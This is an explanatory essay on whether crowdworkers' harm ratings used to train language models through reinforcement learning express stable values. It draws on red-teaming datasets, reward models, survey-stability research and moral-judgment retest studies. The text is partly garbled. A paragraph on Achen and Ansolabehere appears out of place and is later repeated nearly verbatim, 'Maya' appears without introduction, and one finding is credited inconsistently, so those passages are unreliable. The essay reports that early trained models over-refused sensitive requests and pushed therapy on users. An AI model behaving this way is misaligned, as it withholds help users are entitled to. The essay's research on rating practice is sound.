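# Do crowdworkers' harm ratings express stable values that AI can be aligned to?

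## How harm ratings are collected and used to train AI

Large language models are AI systems that generate text by predicting which words are likely to follow a prompt. Developers first train them on huge collections of human writing, a stage called pre-training. Without further training, a model tends to reproduce what that writing contained, including insults and dangerous advice. Developers have therefore paid people to judge prompts and responses, and have used the judgments to adjust the model. Most of these people are crowdworkers, who take on short tasks through online platforms. Researchers call them annotators, labellers or raters. A harm rating is a rater's judgment of how harmful something is, given as a label, a number or a choice between two items.

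Since at least 2022, developers have used harm ratings as an alignment target, something they train or test a system to conform to. That use makes most sense if the ratings express values, meaning lasting commitments about what matters that a rater would still hold a month later. But a rater might instead form an answer on the spot because the task required one. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how the ratings are produced.

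The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, raters rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several people rated the same output, the developers combine their answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgments so that it can score any output. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce outputs with higher scores.

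### One rating, from hiring to answer

An early and unusually well documented case is the data that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, collected for a "helpful and harmless" assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the whole project, and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) details the harm data.

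Anthropic hired workers for the harm task through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers earn money per task, and Upwork, a site for freelancers. Ganguli and colleagues counted 324 workers, all in the United States, 307 of them from Mechanical Turk. Those 307 earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could make at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage. The Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour. Around 50 people produced about 80% of the material. Payment by the task also led some workers to reuse a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another, which let them produce many conversations with little thought.

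Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep by reading what the workers wrote in the conversations, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They did not screen workers for agreement with other raters.

The workers did red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The instructions were to get the AI to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and they included a short list of possible topics. After each message, the worker saw two replies from the model and picked the more harmful one. Workers got no definition of "harmful". Ganguli and colleagues left it undefined because they considered the concept complex and subjective. Bai and colleagues hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. Workers on the parallel helpfulness task could open a page of expanded instructions with worked examples.

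In early versions of the experiment, some workers had to provoke harmful behaviour and then choose the *least* harmful reply. Bai and colleagues noticed that this confused the workers and led to errors in the data.

Raters marked how strongly they held each preference, from weak to strong. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, so a choice by a rater who was fairly sure counted as much as one by a rater who was appalled. The first and largest batch contained about 42,000 harm comparisons.

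Harm ratings take other forms besides a choice between two replies. After each conversation, Anthropic's workers also rated, from 0 to 4, how well they had succeeded in making the assistant say something bad. For *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from Peking University, more than 70 crowdworkers rated answers in two stages. They first checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to animal abuse, and called the pair safe only if it raised no risk in any of them. Then they ranked several answers to the same question by harmlessness.

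### How far raters agreed

When several people rate the same item, developers usually take the majority answer or the average, after checking how often the raters agree. A common measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

Ganguli and colleagues had three further workers score 1,000 of the conversations on the same 0-to-4 scale. Agreement (kappa) across the original worker and the three reviewers was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers collapsed the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 without the original worker. Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger dataset. Their raters agreed 82% of the time on whether a question and answer were safe, but only 61% of the time on which answer was more harmless. Chance alone would give about 50% on either task, so agreement on the finer question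 was only slightly above chance.

Bai and colleagues compared their workers' choices with those of Anthropic's own researchers and found agreement of about 63%, which they called poor. The figure comes from about 320 comparisons that mix helpfulness with harm, and they suspected the sample was unlucky. They had also tried having workers review one another's choices, and found that people who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores, so low agreement partly reflected hard questions.

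### From choices to scores

In Anthropic's main data the worker who held the conversation also made the choice, so the combining of different people's answers happened inside the reward model, which had to fit one set of scores to everybody's picks. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model. As Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, explain, it assumes that every response has some hidden quality, and that the gap in quality between two responses fixes how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

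P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores one point more than B. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of three gives 95%. Adding ten to every score would not change these predictions, because they depend only on the gap. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. With harm data, the reply that a worker picked as more harmful gets the lower score.

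A one-point gap fits two kinds of crowd equally well: one in which 73 out of 100 people firmly hold that A is less harmful and 27 firmly hold the reverse, and one in which each person would pick A 73 times out of 100 and B the other 27. We therefore can't tell from the gap whether people disagree with each other or individually waver, which is the distinction that matters for whether their values are stable.

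The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a small penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their dataset and 369,000 more that a language model had written. No person had judged a reply to most of these prompts, so the reward model's scores were extrapolated from workers' choices on other prompts.

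At an earlier stage of the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this partly to the instruction that crowdworkers pick the more harmful reply. It had filled the dataset with examples of what to avoid, which taught the model little about how to answer a bad request well.

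Developers can also use ratings to train a safety classifier, sometimes called a guard model, which sorts prompts or responses into safe and unsafe. Ji and colleagues trained one on their labels to moderate a chatbot's answers. An individual rating has very little effect on either kind of model, but thousands together determine what the system treats as harmful.

### What the practice takes for granted

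Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three assumptions in this process: the rater has a view about the response, the task captures that view, and when raters disagree, combining their answers recovers a true signal they share. They think all three are plausible when one response is clearly better than the other, but doubtful when the judgment is abstract, unfamiliar or value-laden, as judgments of harm often are. People sometimes answer without having any view, and combining answers can mislead even when everyone has one.

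In measurement theory, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results, and valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and so gives consistent answers to a different question from the one asked. Similarly, a rater who takes "harmful" to mean "rude" would mark a reply full of swearing as more harmful than a courteous one that explains how to poison a neighbour, and would do so again a month later. These ratings would be reliable but not valid, because they measure rudeness rather than harm.

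Agreement figures such as Anthropic's 63% do not directly measure whether a rater's values are stable or whether the ratings express them. They compare different people's ratings. Two people can disagree for years while each holds a steady view, and they can agree because both misread the question in the same way.

An audit of Anthropic's data found a validity problem that more consistent ratings would not fix. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 conversations in which the reply workers had chosen over an alternative was treated as "harmless". Only 11.8% of these replies were what a developer would want, a refusal or an explanation of why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing a string of punctuation. The remaining 43.7% were harmful but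 had been chosen because the alternative was worse. The auditors classified the replies themselves, so these shares depend on their judgment, although they took care not to dispute the workers' idea of harm. The workers' choices may all have been sincere, and the error comes later, when someone treats the less harmful reply as harmless.

How much this matters depends on what the ratings are for, and Coyne distinguishes three roles that developers tend to conflate. Raters may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the raters' personal values are irrelevant. They may supply *evidence* about some fact or about what the wider community believes. Or they may have *authority*, as a representative sample of the public whose decisions count because of who made them. High agreement is a sensible goal for raters who extend a company's policy but the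 wrong one for raters who represent a divided public. Anthropic's workers had no definition to extend, and a survey answered by 115 of them suggests they weren't representative of the country either, since about two thirds had a college degree, compared with a third of Americans.

### Where human harm ratings enter now

Anthropic began to replace human harm ratings within the same year. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), its researchers kept human ratings for helpfulness but had a language model judge harm using a list of written principles. Buyl and colleagues report that AI raters have since become popular as a cheaper source of preferences. Human rating work also carries ethical risks. Written principles still require judgment because they conflict with one another, and the person or model choosing the better response has to decide which principle takes priority.

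In 2026 safety research, people mostly check labels that an AI system produced. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, had ten raters, paid $12 an hour, judge each sampled item. On model responses, which were deliberately borderline, individual raters matched the AI label 72.6% of the time and the majority matched it 82.7%. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, 18 bilingual raters checked 3,000 outputs and agreed with the AI judge at a kappa of 0.64. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) had two computer science students check only 128 items for its guard-model dataset, and between them they rejected one label. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three AI classifiers vote, and a response counts as unsafe when two of them flag it.

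Checking an AI judge against human labels assumes that people agree enough to set a standard, and sometimes they don't. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and an AI judge labeled the same 1,050 exchanges. One person marked 161 as harmful, the other marked 103, and the judge marked 163. The judge agreed with the first person more closely than the two people agreed with each other.

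Many of these raters also apply someone else's rules. Raters for *BabelSafe* judged whether an item broke a stated rule, and those for *IndicSafe* and *IndicSafeEval* (2026) followed the AI judge's own guidelines, so some of the agreement is unsurprising. The three raters in *CourtGuard* (2026) used a published safety policy and reached an average kappa of 0.786, far higher than Ganguli and colleagues got without a definition. The items differ too much for a clean comparison, but the difference is in the expected direction. In Coyne's terms, these raters extend a policy, and we learn little about their own values from their answers.

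People still set some labels directly. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people re-rated prompts from an existing safety dataset on a four-point harm scale to train a better classifier. When their ratings were reduced to harmful or not harmful, 27.5% of the labels differed from the originals. That share would be lower on ordinary prompts, because the researchers had picked ones that a strong guard model got wrong. None of this work shows how many harm ratings the large laboratories still buy for their own models, but the old ratings are still in use. Chehbouni and colleagues counted more than 200 models that developers had trained on Anthropic's dataset by 2024.

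## What it would take for a rating to express a value

A value guides many judgments over a long time, while a harm rating is one answer about one item. The dataset doesn't include the reasoning that connects the two.

### What a harm rating contains

Suppose a rater sees the prompt "How do I open my front door without the key?" and a reply that correctly explains how to pick the lock. To say how harmful the reply is, she has to predict what would happen if the model gave it to everyone who asked. Some askers have lost their keys, some are burglars, and some of the burglars would have managed without help. She also has to weigh a burglary against someone being locked out for an evening. And she will often have an opinion about what an AI system should be free to explain, which she might hold regardless of the effect on burglaries.

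Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, weigh the outcomes the same way, with one burglary as bad as 100 people locked out. Ana thinks that one asker in 1,000 will commit a burglary that the reply made possible, and that the rest have lost their keys. She expects 1,000 replies to lead to one burglary, as bad as 100 lockouts, and to end 999 lockouts, so she rates the reply harmless. Ben puts the burglars at one in 20. He expects the same 1,000 replies to lead to 50 burglaries, as bad as 5,000 lockouts, and to end only 950 lockouts, so he rates the reply harmful. Their ratings differ because they disagree about how often the reply leads to a burglary. If Ben then reads that burglars hardly ever pick locks, he may switch to Ana's rating without changing his values.

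Someone who moderately favours a policy may tick either "agree" or "not sure" depending on how she reads the boundary that day. Achen estimated the amount of vagueness, applied the estimates to the main earlier study, and found that vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. The odd timing Converse noticed also fits this explanation. If everyone has a steady opinion and each answer differs from it by a new random amount, answers from the first interview will predict those in the third as well as answers from the second do.

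Random errors cancel out when a researcher averages many answers. In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. The averages were far steadier over time than the answers to single questions. With enough questions, the averages were almost as steady as party loyalty, which political scientists regard as one of the most durable political attitudes.

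Another rater, Carla, predicts the same consequences as Ben and weighs them the same way, but believes that adults have a right to ordinary technical knowledge even if some of them misuse it. She should call the reply harmful if the question is about consequences, and harmless if it is an indirect way of asking whether the model should answer. Anthropic's workers had no definition of "harmful", so they would have had to guess which was meant.

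Raters can also disagree at an earlier step, about what the text means. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates ambiguous items, which lack information that a reader needs, from "polyphonic" ones, whose meaning is clear but which allow several valid views. A sentence about taking a "bitch" out may be a threat against a woman or a plan to walk a dog. "I hate boomers" is clear, but people differ over whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. Two raters with identical values may interpret the first sentence differently, and so may one rater on two different days. Disagreement about the second is better evidence of a difference in values, although the raters may only be using different definitions of hate speech.

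*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model of human choice that can accommodate most of these parts. In this model, people evaluate, commensurate and then decide: they judge each option under separate concepts, such as privacy or honesty, put those verdicts on a common scale where they can, and act on the result. Even the first step takes work, since judging whether an action was helpful requires estimating what the other person was trying to do. The process produces a preference, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a "thin" concept because it records only that one option ranks above another. Ben's label, for example, would look the same if he had shared Ana's forecast but cared far more about burglary.

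A developer can therefore learn a rater's values from her ratings only if those values affected her answer, so that she would have answered differently had she cared about other things. The developer must also know what she expected to happen, or have told her what to assume. Ben's values did affect his rating, but nobody could infer them from the label.

### Why the same person gives different answers

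A rating can't express a value that the rater doesn't have. The political scientist Philip Converse raised this possibility about survey answers in 1964, using interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing coins. People's first answers also predicted their third answers just as well as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their second answers should have predicted the third better.

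Converse concluded that, on a given issue, some people hold firm opinions while others have none and answer more or less at random. Researchers call the random answers non-attitudes. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on that question. The model fitted the other questions less well, and he supposed that a small group had genuinely changed their minds. People who had shown an interest in a subject without prompting gave much steadier answers about it.

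Ghafouri and colleagues give the usual explanation for why people answer without an opinion, which is that they want to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. Crowdworkers have another reason, because they earn money by finishing the task.

In the psychologist Paul Slovic's 1995 account, people have considerations that matter to them but no finished ranking of the options, so they build one while answering. The best-known evidence is the preference reversal, in which many people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but then put a higher price on the unlikely one. The size of the prize seems to weigh more heavily when people have to answer with a sum of money. By analogy, a rater might pick one reply as the more harmful of two and still give the other a higher harm score on a numerical scale, without being careless either time. Ghafouri and colleagues treat constructed preferences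 as partial evidence, because these preferences show which considerations a person weighed on that occasion but may not carry over to another setting.

John Zaller, a political scientist, argued that people's answers waver because they hold many conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind most easily at that moment. Zaller (2012), looking back at the book in which he set this out, listed "top-of-the-head attitudes" among its main ideas and credited earlier work, including Converse's.

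Suppose a rater has ten equally weighty considerations about the lock-picking reply, seven of which make it seem harmful and three harmless. If one of them comes to mind at random, she rates the reply harmful 70% of the time, and her ratings on two separate occasions disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If three come to mind and she goes with the majority, she rates it harmful about 82% of the time and contradicts herself about 30% of the time. If she thinks of all ten, she never contradicts herself. She leans towards "harmful" in all three cases, and more thought makes her ratings reflect that more consistently. A person with a non-attitude has no such leaning, though she might form an opinion if she thought for long enough.

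Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks one reply over another in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. But they worry that the percentage alone doesn't rule out other causes. The rater may have no view at all, or her answers may depend on the wording or order of the replies, a pattern a model shouldn't learn.

### Whether the fault lies in the question

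Converse's critics thought he had blamed the public for the faults of the questionnaire. Achen argued in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions and answer categories themselves produce inconsistency. Someone who moderately favours a policy may tick either "agree" or "not sure", depending on how she reads the boundary between them that day. Achen estimated the amount of vagueness, applied the estimates to the main earlier study, and found that vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. This explanation also fits the odd timing that Converse noticed. If everyone has a steady opinion and each answer misses it by a new random amount, answers from the first interview will predict those from the third as well as answers from the second do.

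Random errors in people's answers cancel out when a researcher averages many answers. In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. The averages were far more stable over time than answers to single questions. With enough questions, they could be nearly as stable as party loyalty, the most stable attitude Converse had found.

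The standard formula for this effect needs only the correlation r between answers to one question on two occasions. If k questions all measure the same steady opinion equally well and their errors are independent, the average of all k will correlate with itself at

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose r is 0.4, which would make a single question look very unreliable. An average of ten such questions would reach 0.87, and an average of 20 would reach 0.93. If r is zero because everybody answers at random, the figure for the average stays at zero however many questions there are. The steadiness that Ansolabehere and his colleagues found is therefore hard to explain if the public has no opinions.

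It's easier to reconcile with a public that has broad opinions and improvises the details. A rater may be reliably stricter than most people about drug-related replies, and an average over 20 of them would show it, even if her rating of any particular reply were unreliable. That average would help someone learn her general outlook, but it would be less useful for deciding whether one borderline reply should count as safe. Averaging also preserves consistent mistakes. If she takes "harmful" to mean "rude", or habitually avoids the ends of a scale, her average will be steady but misrepresent how harmful she thinks the replies are.

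Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, argue that neither missing opinions nor bad questions explain most of the changes in people's answers. They asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with other questions in between. Usually the options were profiles, such as two political candidates with different attributes. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer. In a 1948 survey that asked people about their vote a month apart, the range was 11% to 33%, so better questionnaires seem to have made little difference since then. People apparently didn't notice the repetition, since none of the 9,472 people surveyed by Clayton and colleagues, whose design Jenke and King adapted, mentioned having seen a question twice.

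Jenke and King then tried to eliminate this inconsistency. They took four questions from a long-running American election survey and compared the original wording with an improved one. Inconsistency rose slightly on two questions and fell by slightly more on the other two, but none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. To test Zaller's explanation, they placed an identical prompt before the question each time they asked it, so that the same considerations would be fresh in people's minds. This made almost no difference. They propose that much of the variation is "intrinsic human stochasticity", randomness in people themselves that would remain however good the question was.

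Four rewordings can't rule out that some questionnaires are at fault, and a single cue may not control which of a dozen considerations a person thinks of next. The new label, "stochasticity", is also broad. Jenke and King allow that people may add to the randomness by answering from whatever considerations are salient, so Zaller could still be right about the mechanism. They quote an old complaint by Zaller and Stanley Feldman that "measurement error" is just another name for unexplained variance, and the same complaint would apply to "stochasticity" if nobody could find its causes. Jenke and King do look for causes in people's decision-making, attention and state of mind.

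How much a harm rating reveals about the rater's views depends heavily on whether everybody wavers a little or some people waver a lot. If a person gives one of two answers with probability p each time, the chance that she contradicts herself when asked twice is 2p(1 − p). A 23% contradiction rate would result if everybody gave their usual answer about 87% of the time, and then every rating would be decent evidence of what the rater thinks. The same rate would result if 54% of people never wavered and 46% picked either answer with equal probability, and then nearly half the ratings would be worthless. Asking twice can't distinguish these cases, but asking ten times could, provided people forgot their earlier answers. About 24% of people would answer the same way every time in the first case, compared with 54% in the second.

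### When neither option is worse

A careful rater with clear values can also answer inconsistently because the comparison has no settled answer. Suppose one reply gives away a private person's home address and another is a joke that demeans an ethnic group. A rater who cares about both privacy and dignity may be unable to say which is worse. Adding the person's phone number to the first reply would definitely make it worse. If the original replies had been equally bad, the first would now be worse than the joke. But many people would hesitate just as much as before, so they can't have found the original replies equally bad.

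The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such cases reveal a relation beyond better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". In her view, the two items are still comparable. Other philosophers call them incomparable, meaning that no ranking relation holds between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "preferential gap" for any pair in which a person neither prefers one option nor finds them equal. They cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

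A rating task usually requires an answer anyway. If the rater marks the address as more harmful on Monday and the joke on Friday, her choices differ, but she hasn't contradicted herself, because on neither day did she believe that the one she marked was worse. She would have contradicted herself if she had believed it each time and had learned nothing new in between.

Some decision theorists object that gaps in a person's preferences leave her open to exploitation. For example, someone who can't rank a job in law against a job in music might have an offer from a law firm with a £1,000 bonus. She could swap it for the music job, then swap the music job for the same law job without the bonus. She would lose £1,000, though neither trade looked like a mistake. Johan Gustafsson uses an argument of this type to conclude that rational preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two options,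 a person either prefers one or counts them as equal. Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen reply that the job seeker can protect herself by never accepting something worse than an option she has already turned down. She may still swap law for music, but she won't then take the law job without the bonus. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with this reply. The danger is remote for raters anyway, since they judge one pair of replies at a time and don't trade anything.

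The usual kind of reward model still has trouble fitting her ratings. Suppose she marks the address with the phone number as worse than the address alone 95% of the time, but splits evenly when she compares either version with the joke. To fit the 95%, the model must score the two versions about three points apart, but to fit the even splits, it must give the joke the same score as both versions, which is impossible. If it keeps the three-point gap and scores the joke halfway between them, it will predict splits of 82 to 18 against one version and 18 to 82 against the other, instead of her actual 50–50 on both.

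Developers could let raters mark a pair of replies as too hard to compare. That answer differs from "about equally harmful", and raters can't give it on a scale that runs from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other.

### Whether a judgment must be stable to deserve authority

Suppose a rater marks replies about safer drug use as harmful in January because she thinks they encourage people to take drugs. In spring she volunteers at a clinic, reads the research and talks to people who use drugs. By June she rates the same replies harmless. Her ratings have poor test-retest stability, so a developer who kept only consistent raters would exclude her. But her June ratings are a better guide for an AI system than her January ones, because they reflect what she has learned.

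Perhaps Maya wanted people to stay alive all along, and revised her forecast rather than her values. In that case an AI system could aim at her informed preferences, the ones she would have if she knew the relevant facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution, which might extend to what people would come to want if they thought harder. But they point out that preferences also change when people drift, adapt to what is available to them, or deliberately take up a new way of life. The later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, and it isn't clear which a system should serve. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at several levels and over different stretches of time, and that a system fitted to their preferences at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

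This does not excuse a rater who reverses herself within ten minutes for no reason. Maya's change counts in her favour because she can explain it. Her explanation would be much less convincing if her answers had also changed with the order of the replies or the time of day. A judgment that deserves authority should change when, and only when, the person learns something relevant. Even this weaker requirement applies to her judgment rather than to each choice. A rater who finds two replies on a par may pick either, as long as she still thinks neither is worse.

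Suppose a rater named Victor marks any friendly story about a same-sex couple as harmful, in January and in June, whatever the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it lasts over time, survives rephrasing, predicts behaviour and fits the person's related attitudes. Victor's ratings could show all four. They would then express one of his values about as well as a rating can, but that wouldn't settle whether an AI system should conform to that value.

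His prejudice may depend on a false belief, such as that these stories damage children, and he might give it up if he learned otherwise. If he knew all the facts and still objected, measuring his views further wouldn't settle whether his rating should count. One could argue that his opinion counts the same as anyone's, because voters' motives don't matter in a fair vote. One could also argue that the question was about harm, and that dislike is poor evidence of harm. The right answer depends on his role as a rater, in Coyne's sense. A representative sample of the public would have to include people like Victor, but a panel whose job is to find out who gets hurt would not need to.

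Adding more raters won't necessarily fix the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters are insensitive to some kind of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their ratings will almost certainly do harm. They suggest choosing raters from among the people most directly affected, or even, when disagreement is serious, giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. They defend this partly on grounds of justice and partly because affected people tend to know more about the effects. The argument from knowledge is safer, because a rule that always favoured the strongest objection would let Victor decide if he was angry enough.

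### Preferences or standards as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should stop trying to align AI with preferences. They argue, drawing on the problems above, that preferences are thin, have gaps, change over time and can be unacceptable. Other people also shape them, as do social norms, some of which are oppressive. The underlying claim is that people derive their preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences is unlikely to extend them to new cases in ways people would endorse.

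They add that harm ratings mostly aren't preferences in the ordinary sense. A rater who compares two replies for harmfulness is judging how well each meets a criterion, which they call a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgment. She may laugh at a joke in one reply and want to hear another, and still mark that reply as more harmful. On this reading, her rating is evidence about a standard, much as a referee's call is evidence about whether a player was offside, and RLHF is a way to teach a model that standard.

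They propose replacing preferences with norms that suit the AI system's social role, and say the people concerned should negotiate and agree on these norms. A general-purpose system's role is to be a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, recognises that the user's values can take priority over a passing request, and may refuse to harm others. It could serve Maya before and after she changed her mind without having to decide which view was really hers.

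The comparison with a referee also shows a weakness in the proposal. Referees share a rule book, but if nobody has told the raters what "harmful" means, each may apply a private standard, and the reward model will learn a blend that no one proposed. Writing a definition would help, but someone has to choose it, and the people negotiating the norms could have non-attitudes about them, or improvise, as easily as raters do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a research agenda rather than a trial, so they have no data on whether people's views about norms are more stable than their views about replies.

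Preferences also have a serious defence, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report part of it themselves. In narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people trade cost against quality without much trouble, and a single score represents their preferences well enough. Many harm comparisons may be like this. Almost anyone can see, without a theory of value, that working instructions for a bomb are more harmful than a polite refusal.

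A more ambitious defence rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, so that a number U can represent how highly that person ranks each outcome. Suppose the AI system's preferences satisfy the axioms too, and that it prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then its overall score for any outcome x has to be a weighted sum of people's own scores:

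U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

It's hard to object to an AI system that respects unanimous wishes, so anyone who rejects adding up preferences has to deny one of the theorem's other premises. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that human preferences are complete. The theorem also requires people to share the same beliefs about what will happen, which Ana and Ben don't. It applies most naturally to preferences about one's own welfare, and harm ratings aren't preferences of that kind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted stories. Most say yes, and a developer who adds up the answers learns what people would enjoy but not whether the model should produce the stories.

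The simplest defence of preferences doesn't depend on a theorem. If the people who have to live with an AI system reject its standard, it's hard to see what would entitle a company or a philosopher to overrule them. Even the agreement that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want would depend on what people were willing to accept. On this view, preferences remain the final authority, and the only mistake was to ask people about individual replies instead of the rules for producing them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that an agreement involves more than counting preferences, because people have to offer one another reasons. Ana and Ben, for example, could begin by finding out how many burglars pick locks.

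## Asking the same person twice

One way to test whether a judgment is stable is to ask for it again. Psychologists commonly report how consistent people's answers are when they retake a questionnaire, but researchers who collect moral judgments for AI systems almost always ask each question only once. Most of what they know about the stability of these judgments comes from hypothetical decisions about kidney transplants.

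### Who should get the kidney

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. A table listed eight features of each patient, such as the years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices and took about 22 minutes. Participants completed up to five sessions, usually about two days apart.

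Six of the choices came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients each time to make the repeats harder to recognise. In the two easiest choices, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two harder ones, each patient had the advantage on two features and they tied on the rest. In the hardest two, each patient had the advantage on four.

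Keswani and colleagues define response stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated scenario that match her more common answer. Someone who saw a scenario ten times and chose Patient A eight times has a response stability of 0.8, meaning she departed from her more common answer 20% of the time. On average, people departed from their more common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and least often on the two easy ones.

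Those percentages look small partly because the measure compares people's answers with their own most common answer. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would score above 0.5, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. Her score would average 0.66 over six showings (three sessions) and 0.62 over ten (five sessions), so she would seem to depart from her usual answer only 34% to 38% of the time, despite having no view at all. A rate of 20% is therefore more than half the rate expected from random answers.

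The percentages also can't be compared directly with figures from studies that ask a question only twice. If a person splits her ten answers eight to two, 20% of her answers are departures, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of answers conflict, or 36%. If everyone were equally unsteady, the 23% of people who changed their answers in Jenke and King's surveys would correspond to departures of about 13% here, so the two sets of results are quite similar.

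Of the study's 1,410 participants, 1,227 remained after the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five. The results describe only the 404. People who pay attention and keep returning to a repetitive task are probably more careful than those who leave, so a typical crowdworker's ratings may well be less stable than these figures suggest.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a smaller, earlier project by some of the same researchers, had similar results. The researchers invited people to up to ten sessions over two weeks and analysed 19 people in one study and 52 in another. In the larger study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three uncontroversial scenarios, but only 86% to 88% on three controversial ones. Answering by coin toss would have given about 60%. In total, 47 of the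 52 people changed at least one answer.

Misclicks don't explain these changes in people's answers. Participants in the larger study had to confirm every choice, and on the repeated scenarios they went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes either, since people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. On one of the controversial scenarios, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice.

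That same scenario shows how a retest, unlike a reward model's scores, can distinguish people who disagree with one another from people who change their own answers. People's choices split 53% to 47%, so two people picked at random would agree about half the time. But the average and spread of response stability that Boerstler and colleagues report imply that two answers from the same person would match nearly 80% of the time, so most of the split came from people who steadily disagreed with one another.

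Participants switched about as often in retests of sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice a few people to save more. According to Boerstler and colleagues, Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found in 2023 that 8% to 20% of participants moved from "should" to "should not" or the other way. Participants answering at random would have switched half the time. In 2017, Erik Helzer and colleagues reported that differences in people's general leaning on such dilemmas were fairly stable over time. The two findings are compatible because a person can change her answer to one dilemma while her average over many stays almost the same.

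### Close calls

People changed their answers more often when the two patients were hard to choose between. Keswani and colleagues used each person's other choices to estimate how much weight she gave each feature, scored both patients in the repeated scenarios with those weights, and counted a scenario as difficult for her if the two scores were close. Answers were also less stable among people who took more features into account and, less clearly, among people who deliberated for longer.

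Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than random noise, because it is associated with how people think. But noise would also make answers less stable on difficult cases, because a small random influence is more likely to change a close decision than a clear one.

Part of the link could also come from how Boerstler and colleagues measured difficulty. Someone who clicks at random shows no consistent concern for any feature, so her estimated weights will be near zero and every scenario will look like a close call for her. The researchers avoided most of this problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. They still found that stability on the controversial scenarios rose with the gap between the patients' scores (rank correlation 0.54).

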